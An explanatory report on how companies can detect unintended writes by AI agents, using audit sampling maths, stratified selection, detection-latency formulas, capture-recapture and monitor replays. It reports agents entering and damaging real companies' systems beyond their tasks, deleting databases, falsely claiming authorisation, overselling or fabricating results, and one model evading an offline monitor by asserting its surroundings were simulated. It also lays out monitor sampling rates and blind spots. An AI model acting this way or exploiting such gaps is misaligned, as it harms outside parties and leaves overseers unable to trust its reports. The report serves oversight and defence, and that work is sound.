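If an agent types 1957 instead of 1975, a careful reader can see the mistake because the transcript shows both the request and the edit. But a company whose agents finish thousands of runs a day can't have people read every transcript. It can instead have reviewers closely examine a subset of finished runs, called an *audit sample*. The rarer the bad runs, the larger the sample has to be to include one.

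### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose that a share $p$ of all runs contains an unintended write, and that reviewers pick $n$ runs at random. Each pick misses the bad runs with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ picks miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one bad run is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If one run in 1,000 is bad, reviewing 100 runs gives a 9.5% chance of finding at least one bad run, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 reviews. In general, if a fraction $p$ of runs is bad, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ reviews, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

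The same calculation gives the *rule of three*, which applies when reviewers find nothing. If $n$ random reviews are all clean, the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of bad runs is below about $3/n$. At any higher rate, $n$ clean reviews would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean reviews, the limit is about 1%, so a company with 10,000 runs a day could still have almost 100 bad ones.

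Both formulas assume that a reviewer who opens a bad run always recognises it. If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of the bad runs they open, $p$ becomes $ps$ in the first formula, and the limit after a clean sample rises to $3/(ns)$. ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, distinguishes *sampling risk*, the risk that the sample differs from the whole, from *non-sampling risk*, which covers everything else, such as an auditor who looks at a false invoice and accepts it. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

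### Six bad runs among 141,006

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking exercises and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered a real company's systems. We can use these numbers to calculate how well a random sample would have detected such runs.

A 1% sample contains 1,410 runs. Each of the six bad runs has a 99% chance of not being in it, so the chance of finding any of them is

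$$1-0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%$$

By far the most likely result is a sample with no bad runs. Using the rule of three, reviewers could then have concluded only that the full set contained fewer than about 300 bad runs, a limit 50 times the number Anthropic found.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers must audit a share $f$ of the runs such that $(1-f)^6 = 0.05$. This gives $f = 39.3\%$, or about 55,400 runs. The simpler formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, gives about 70,400 because it assumes reviewers can pick the same transcript more than once. If they did sample that way, 70,400 picks would cover only about 55,400 different transcripts. The two methods give nearly the same answer for small samples, where repeats are rare.

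Reviewing 55,400 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Ten minutes is optimistic, since the runs in which Claude attacked real systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Finding every incident takes a much larger sample than finding one bad run. Four of the six bad runs were part of one incident, an attack on a single company, and the other two incidents had one run each. A sample of 55,400 runs would have had a 13% chance of including at least one run from all three incidents. Raising that to 95% would have taken about 137,400 runs, almost the whole set.

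Imperfect reviewers need larger samples still:

| Share of bad runs that reviewers recognise | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55,400 |
| 80% | 69,300 |
| 50% | 110,800 |
| 30% | Impossible; reading all 141,006 gives 88% |

These figures assume that reviewers miss each bad run independently. Four runs that attacked the same company probably look similar, so a reviewer who misjudged one might well misjudge them all.

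Human reviewers can also dismiss a monitor's correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Those reviewers were judging training tasks rather than agents' writes, but dismissing correct warnings would lower $s$ in the same way. If a monitor flags 90% of bad runs and reviewers accept 90% of those flags, $s$ is 81%.

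### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

Reviewers can find a bad run with far fewer reviews if they know where bad runs are likely to be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs it made for the UK institute. A random review of 11 of those runs would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, while the same chance in the other set would have required 55,400 reviews.

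Financial auditors face a similar problem, because a few large or unusual transactions carry much of the risk. The auditing standard ISA 530 describes *stratification*, which means dividing items into groups with similar characteristics and sampling each group separately. An auditor might examine a large share of the biggest payments and a small share of the rest. Auditors can also pick out suspicious items directly, but ISA 500 does not count this as sampling, because the results can't be reliably extended to the items they left out.

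Suppose a company can review 1,000 of its 100,000 agent runs, and ten of the 100,000 are bad. It believes the 2,000 runs with access to customer accounts are the riskiest. The table shows the chance of finding at least one bad run.

| Selection | Eight of the ten are in the risky group | All ten are in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 from all runs | 10% | 10% |
| Stratified, 500 from each group | 90% | 5% |
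| Risk-based, all 1,000 from the risky group | 99.6% | 0% |

Stratified selection is slightly less likely to catch a bad write in the first case, but it still has some chance in the second. That matters because companies can be wrong about where the risk is. Before July, Anthropic's exercises seemed to have no internet access, and Anthropic later acknowledged that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. An audit plan based on that impression could have skipped the runs that went wrong.

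To estimate an overall rate from a stratified sample, reviewers have to weight each group's rate by its share of all runs. Suppose they find two bad runs among the 500 from the risky group and none among the other 500. The risky group is only 2% of the 100,000 runs, so its rate of 0.4% corresponds to eight bad runs. Without weighting, two in 1,000 would suggest 200. By the rule of three, the 500 clean reviews can't rule out a rate of up to 0.6% in the other group, or nearly 590 bad runs. Anthropic used a similar weighting to estimate how often its models excused reckless or dishonest acts in training by calling the environment simulated. It graded samples from families of tasks, then weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family.

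Anthropic also varies how much it monitors its own staff's use of its models, as described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A security commentator's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates for the period up to July:

| Activity | Share that a monitoring model reads |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in common agent harnesses | All |
| Impactful tool calls in common coding harnesses | 25% |
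| Other reasoning in sessions with tools | 5% |
| Other internal traffic with tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second filter removes false alarms, and people read about 50 cases a week.

Rates like these depend on whether the monitor samples single actions or whole runs. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely had about 2,070 actions. The attack took up about 150 of them, from when the model discovered the real company to when it lost access to it. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of all actions would read about four from this run, with about a one in four chance of reading any from the attack. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of whole runs would have only a one in 500 chance of reading this one, but would then see the whole attack. Sampling actions therefore gives a better chance of noticing a long attack, provided that one action is enough to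 recognise it.

### How long an audit takes to find something

A sampling rate also determines how long a company waits. Suppose that agents make $r$ bad writes a day, that reviewers examine a share $f$ of runs, and that they recognise a share $s$ of the bad writes they see. They then find $rfs$ bad writes a day on average, so the expected wait for the first one is

$$T = \frac{1}{r f s}$$

If agents make one bad write a week and reviewers check 5% of runs, catching 80% of the bad writes in them, reviewers find an average of 0.04 bad writes a week. The expected wait for the first find is 25 weeks, by which time the agents will have made about 25 bad writes. If the writes occur independently at a steady rate, the wait has a 5% chance of exceeding 75 weeks. With only one bad write a year, the expected wait is 25 years.

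Reviewing more runs shortens the wait in proportion, but cutting it to two weeks in the weekly example would require reviewing 62.5% of all runs. For a fixed number of reviews, the wait depends on how common bad runs are. If Anthropic's reviewers used their 50 weekly reviews on random runs, and one run in 23,500 was bad, as in the July review, they would wait about nine years for the first bad one, even if they recognised every bad run they opened. A company with this many runs therefore needs software to choose which ones people read.

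Reviewers who draw their sample once a month instead of every day find just as many bad writes, but the writes are on average about two weeks older when drawn. Infrequent audits matter more if transcripts expire between them. A company that audits every quarter and keeps transcripts for 30 days can sample only the last third of the quarter. If it still reviews 5% of what remains, the expected wait in the example rises from 25 weeks to about 75.

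The formula gives the time until the audit finds its first bad write, not how long each bad write goes unnoticed. In the example, the audit catches 4% of bad writes, and the other 96% stay hidden unless someone finds them another way. If an agent makes a mistake once, such as entering a single wrong date of birth, the chance of catching it stays at 4% however long the company waits. Sampling works better for mistakes that agents repeat, because once reviewers find one instance, they know what to search for in all the other runs.

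### The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

In July, Anthropic tried to review every hacking exercise in which Claude could have reached the internet. Before then, Anthropic says, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

To get results quickly, Anthropic used an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent looks through the material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the transcript of the January incident, which Anthropic found only in August.

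Even a perfect review of all 141,006 runs would have missed that incident, because the January run wasn't one of them. The formulas so far give the chance of finding a bad run that is on the list reviewers sample from. If only a share $g$ of bad runs is on that list, the chance of finding a given bad run is $gfs$, which cannot exceed $g$. The rule of three has the same limit, since a clean sample is no evidence about runs that reviewers could not have picked.

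Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of *subagents*, agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. Claude found the four known incidents, in seven runs, and no others as severe.

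A random sample of 9.2 million transcripts would have had only a 13% chance of including any of the seven runs. The filter did far better because it selected for internet access, which every such incident must involve. It was therefore not designed to find an agent that corrupts a record in its own company's database, which requires no internet access.

The search found no other incidents, but the strength of that evidence depends on how sensitive the search was. It found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. If those were a fair test, its sensitivity would be at least 47% with 95% confidence, since a less sensitive search would find all four less than 5% of the time. But Anthropic designed the search after studying these incidents, so it may be better at finding similar ones than unfamiliar ones.

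"No others as severe" also does not rule out milder cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from evaluations and everyday work inside the company. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

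### Checking that the list is complete

Runs can be missing from an audit's list because nobody recorded them. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many other computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

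The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap, though it did not involve agents' writes. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording chats they would have flagged, so none of those chats reached reviewers at the time.

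To find items missing from a list, auditors normally start from a different record. The US auditing standard on sampling, AS 2315, gives the example of a company that may have left some debts out of its accounts. Checking the listed debts can't reveal the missing ones. An auditor can instead look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether the older debts they settled were listed.

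The equivalent for agents is to start with a record of what reached the outside world and trace each entry back to a transcript. A network log made outside the agent's sandbox would show a connection to a stranger's server whether or not the run was on anyone's list. Anthropic says that it and its partner Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complains in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter also refers to an earlier question about evidence other than transcripts.

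For changes inside its own systems, a company could compare the number of agent sessions in its database log with the number of transcripts it has stored. If the log shows 1,000 sessions and the archive holds 970 transcripts, the 30 sessions without transcripts deserve attention before any random sample.

### Estimating what two reviews both missed

If two reviews cover the same runs, the overlap between the bad writes they find gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

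Suppose that one review finds 12 bad writes and another finds 10, with six in common. The second review found half of the first one's 12. If it also found half of all the others, its 10 finds are half of the total, which must be about 20. In general, if the reviews find $n_1$ and $n_2$ bad writes, of which $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

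Together the reviews found 16 different bad writes, so they probably missed about four. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviews had overlapped on five bad writes, the estimate would have been about seven missed, and if they had overlapped on seven, only about two.

The method assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that a write found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is rarely true, because some writes are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 40 bad writes, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each review catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each review finds 20 bad writes, and about 16.4 of those are found by both. The estimated total is then about 24, which suggests that the two reviews together missed only one. They actually missed about 16, nearly all of them subtle.

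Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the wide scan found those three and one more. The formula therefore gives a total of $3 \times 4 / 3 = 4$, which would mean that no incidents remain hidden. This estimate adds almost nothing to the scan's own result, because the first search never covered the January transcript and the people who designed the wide scan knew what all four incidents looked like.

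Two reviews are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence, for instance one reading transcripts and the other comparing databases before and after each run. It also helps if the second team doesn't see the first team's findings. METR, which is investigating Anthropic's incidents, has access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened, so it could search some of them without knowing what Anthropic had flagged. But both teams would still be reading transcripts, and would probably both miss a write that looks harmless there.

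## Do agents, or programs that read their reasoning, report the damage?

In the best-known cases, the agents described the damage after somebody asked, though in principle an agent could report an unintended change within seconds of making it. A program that reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls could be nearly as fast, but most evidence that such programs work comes from the companies that built them.

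### Admissions on request

Replit's agent eventually described what it had done to Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, "when questioned", admitted to running unauthorised commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. Tom's Hardware also reports that it admitted this "when pushed". The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back, but he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

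After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the founder, Crane, asked it why, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had contacted the hosting company's chief executive within ten minutes, so he probably didn't need the agent to tell him that something was wrong. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. If so, it had no reason to report anything, because it didn't know it had touched live data. It is unclear whether either agent mentioned the deletion before its user asked.

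A model composes such an answer from the text of the session and the wording of the question, so Crane gives it too much weight by treating it as a confession "on the record". Anthropic showed how much the wording matters by inserting questions into recorded runs from its four incidents. Opus 4.7 had deleted a stranger's account, but in 75% of samples it first answered that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system. In one reply, it listed the deletion among the things it should not have done and added that it had probably removed a real user's record.

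A pointed question at the end of that run might therefore have revealed the deletion the same day, about three months before Anthropic found it. The same question would have been less useful with other models. The early version of Opus 4.6 claimed in every sample that it was authorised, and never said it was most likely attacking an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, whereas a reporting system needs models to admit harm to observers.

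### Agents that could have raised the alarm

During the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents could see what the others were doing. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to search about 1,300 transcripts for any agent that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, at most about one in 200, and none of these agents actually alerted a human. Many agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

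The few agents that considered sending an alert did not send one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted a call on the board for urgent containment, but the board's readers were other agents.

The search may have missed some cases, but only a large number of missed cases would change the conclusion. But the agents had no user to write to and weren't told to report problems, so the finding may not apply to an office assistant whose user is reading along.

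In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried seven more times. If the command had worked, or if the repeated attempts had alerted someone, the run could have ended before the agent entered a stranger's machine.

### How often agents disclose their own mistakes

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks, each with an obstacle to completing it. All 11 showed some form of deception, such as not reporting a failure or claiming to have done something they had not. The obstacles make deception more likely than in ordinary work, so records of real sessions are also useful.

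Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying it was finished when it wasn't. That share grew over the period studied, while the overall rate of episodes fell.

Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and the developer had to correct the agent in 91.49% of those. Vaughan (2026) puts the share in which the agent corrected itself at 2.99%, or about 45 episodes. These figures don't measure how often agents report their mistakes first, because the study counts an episode only if the developer objected. It leaves out mistakes that an agent disclosed and fixed before the developer had reason to complain, as well as mistakes that nobody noticed.

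For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce used a language model to compare what agents told their users with what the transcripts showed, so the study does not depend on complaints. The model read real sessions, some of them from a collection that Tang and colleagues also used. In 1.8% of the 8,600 sessions, it found severe "overselling", meaning that the agent gave a misleadingly good account of its work and either did so blatantly or caused serious consequences.

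In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask its user 16 questions about a software project and record the answers. The tool for asking them was broken and returned only blanks. The agent made up all the answers and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled decisions. The user discovered this when they read a summary of decisions nobody had asked them to make.

The researchers found omissions harder to detect than false claims, because proving that an agent left something out requires checking the whole transcript. The invented shop's agent made such an omission when its closing message mentioned the postcodes but not the addresses. The 1.8% figure may therefore exclude many reports that were accurate but incomplete.

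OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The model produces a second output, the confession, and training rewards the confession only for honesty. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to a tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for the original bad behaviour.

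Particle News reports that the trained model confessed 74.3% of the time on average, and at least half the time in 11 of 12 sets of tests. It also reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%. If the model failed to confess about a quarter of its violations, the 4.4% is presumably a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025) reports a higher confession rate, 89.7%, in hacking tests.

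If an agent reported its violations at the end of each task, someone could learn of a bad write within minutes. But an agent can only report a violation it recognises as one. If the shop's agent thought the billing address was the right one, it would not have reported an error.

### Before, during or after the run

A separate monitoring program can report damage even if the agent doesn't. The monitor is usually another language model, which receives the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and judges whether something is wrong. It can't detect damage until it reads this material, so the detection delay depends partly on when it does.

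Suppose a run lasts for a time $L$ and the agent makes a bad write at time $w$. The monitor takes $Q$ to read the material and send an alert, and staff take $H$ to recognise the problem. For an *offline* monitor, which reads the transcript after the run has finished, the latency is

$$T = (L - w) + Q + H$$

A *live* monitor reads each action as it happens, so the first term is zero and $T = Q + H$. A *blocking* monitor checks each action before the harness carries it out, so flagged writes never happen.

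In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model deleted the account at about action 1,911 of 2,074, with about 8% of the run left. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so at a steady pace the remaining actions would have taken between about 45 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. Even an offline monitor, which reads the transcript after the run ends, could have raised an alert that day if it had read the transcript promptly. Live monitoring matters more for runs that continue for days after the first bad write.

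One argument for not stepping in too early is that agents resolve some errors through ordinary progress on the task (*When to Intervene?*, 2026). For example, a shopping agent might flip back and forth between two product pages for a while before choosing one. Waiting makes sense for an error like this, but not for a deletion. The study records recovery and visible recognition of the error separately, since either can happen without the other. If an agent overwrites a record and then restores it without saying so, nobody learns that the record was wrong in the meantime.

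A program can also block a change without telling anyone. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for its tests that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts someone. Auto mode, a feature of its coding product Claude Code, denies a risky action, tells the agent why and lets it try something else. It asks the user only after three denials in a row. This keeps work moving, but the user may never find out that the agent tried to delete something.

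### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

Anthropic replayed its first three incidents to see which monitors would have caught them. It reports that its new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but gives no rate. For two other monitors it gives more detail:

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed: flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
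| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught: flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm in its reasoning |

Auto mode would have blocked the incidents with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks it mostly failed on the third incident because that run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, which its instructions allow. When auto mode blocked Opus 4.7 in a limited number of reruns, the model generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

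The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result without the preceding context were much more likely to take it as evidence of a real system. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read OpenAI's transcripts. It often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript.

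Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the monitor flagged the third incident only when it could read the reasoning, possibly because the tool calls and results alone didn't make the harm clear. An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises a flag. Based on Anthropic's results, this would have caught all three incidents, but staff would have to deal with the false alarms from both runs.

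Anthropic also reports that the classifiers that stop its customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. This is little evidence that the classifiers can detect unintended writes, because the opening instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise, triggered them. They would have blocked an exercise that went exactly as planned. When Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every run, including many from before the model had reached the internet. OpenAI says its own customer safeguards would also have flagged its models' answers in the ExploitGym test as unsafe, but this is likewise little evidence that they can detect unintended writes.

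### Known incidents and unknown ones

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This claim has the same weakness as Anthropic's replay, because in both cases the company tested its own monitor on an incident it had already studied. OpenAI says hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. It does not say whether the monitor would have flagged the stray file in April or the first notes in May, which looked far less alarming than the July activity.

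Catching all three incidents is still weak evidence that a monitor is reliable, because one that catches only 37% of such incidents would catch all three about 5% of the time. Neither company gives a false-alarm rate for these monitors, so readers can't tell whether staff could have kept up with the alerts. Anthropic comes closest, saying that it doesn't use auto mode or the customer classifiers in hacking tests because of their "high flag rate".

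The study by Tang and colleagues gives some idea of how often a model raises false alarms when it reads real sessions. The model flagged 29,896 episodes in a first pass, then rejected 46% of them as unsupported in a second. Some of the rejected episodes involved behaviour that the developer didn't mind, and in others the model had attributed a failure to the agent without seeing the relevant files or tool calls. After this second check, human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. The model could see the developer's complaints, whereas a live monitor has to judge an action before anyone has complained.

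A fairer test would run a monitor on everyday work whose faults nobody knows yet, and count both what it finds and how often it is wrong. Anthropic did part of this in August, when it ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no model breaking out of its sandbox, but they did find several configuration mistakes that models had used. Anthropic doesn't report how many alerts were false.

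Anthropic says more about an older system, which checks training tasks for flaws such as opportunities to cheat. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks. These were faulty tasks rather than unintended writes, but a monitor for writes would also need people to judge its alerts. Neither company says, in its account of its incidents, how many unintended writes a monitor in daily use has found, or how quickly.

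All of the replayed incidents were also hacking exercises, so they provide no evidence on whether a monitor would catch unintended changes in other kinds of work. A monitor might do well at the invented shop, since it would see a request about postcodes followed by a command that changed delivery addresses. It might also notice an agent entering 1957 instead of the requested 1975.

### Records that the agent doesn't keep

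An agent's record of its own actions can be inaccurate, and it can lack details that an investigation needs. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The researchers could not tell from the transcripts alone how much was missing, so they picked 100 messages at random from OpenAI's package store, which the agents had written to, and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

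A database or package store carries out writes itself, so its log can show when a write happened and which login made it, even if the agent didn't notice the write or described it incorrectly. Opus 4.7 could say only that it had *probably* deleted a user's record, but the company's database could show whether the record was gone. At Replit, the agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, and Lemkin found out by trying to restore it.

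Such a log is independent only if the agent can't change it, so an operator should keep it on a separate system that the agent's login can't reach. Investigators still need the transcript to learn why the agent made the change, and which agent it was if several share a login. Comparing the log with the transcripts can reveal missing transcripts, and a tool call with no matching log entry may mean that the write failed or went to a different system.

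When an agent changes somebody else's system, that system's owner usually has the only independent log. The operator may have to contact the owner to learn what the agent changed, and the owner may delete the log before then if nobody has told them it matters.
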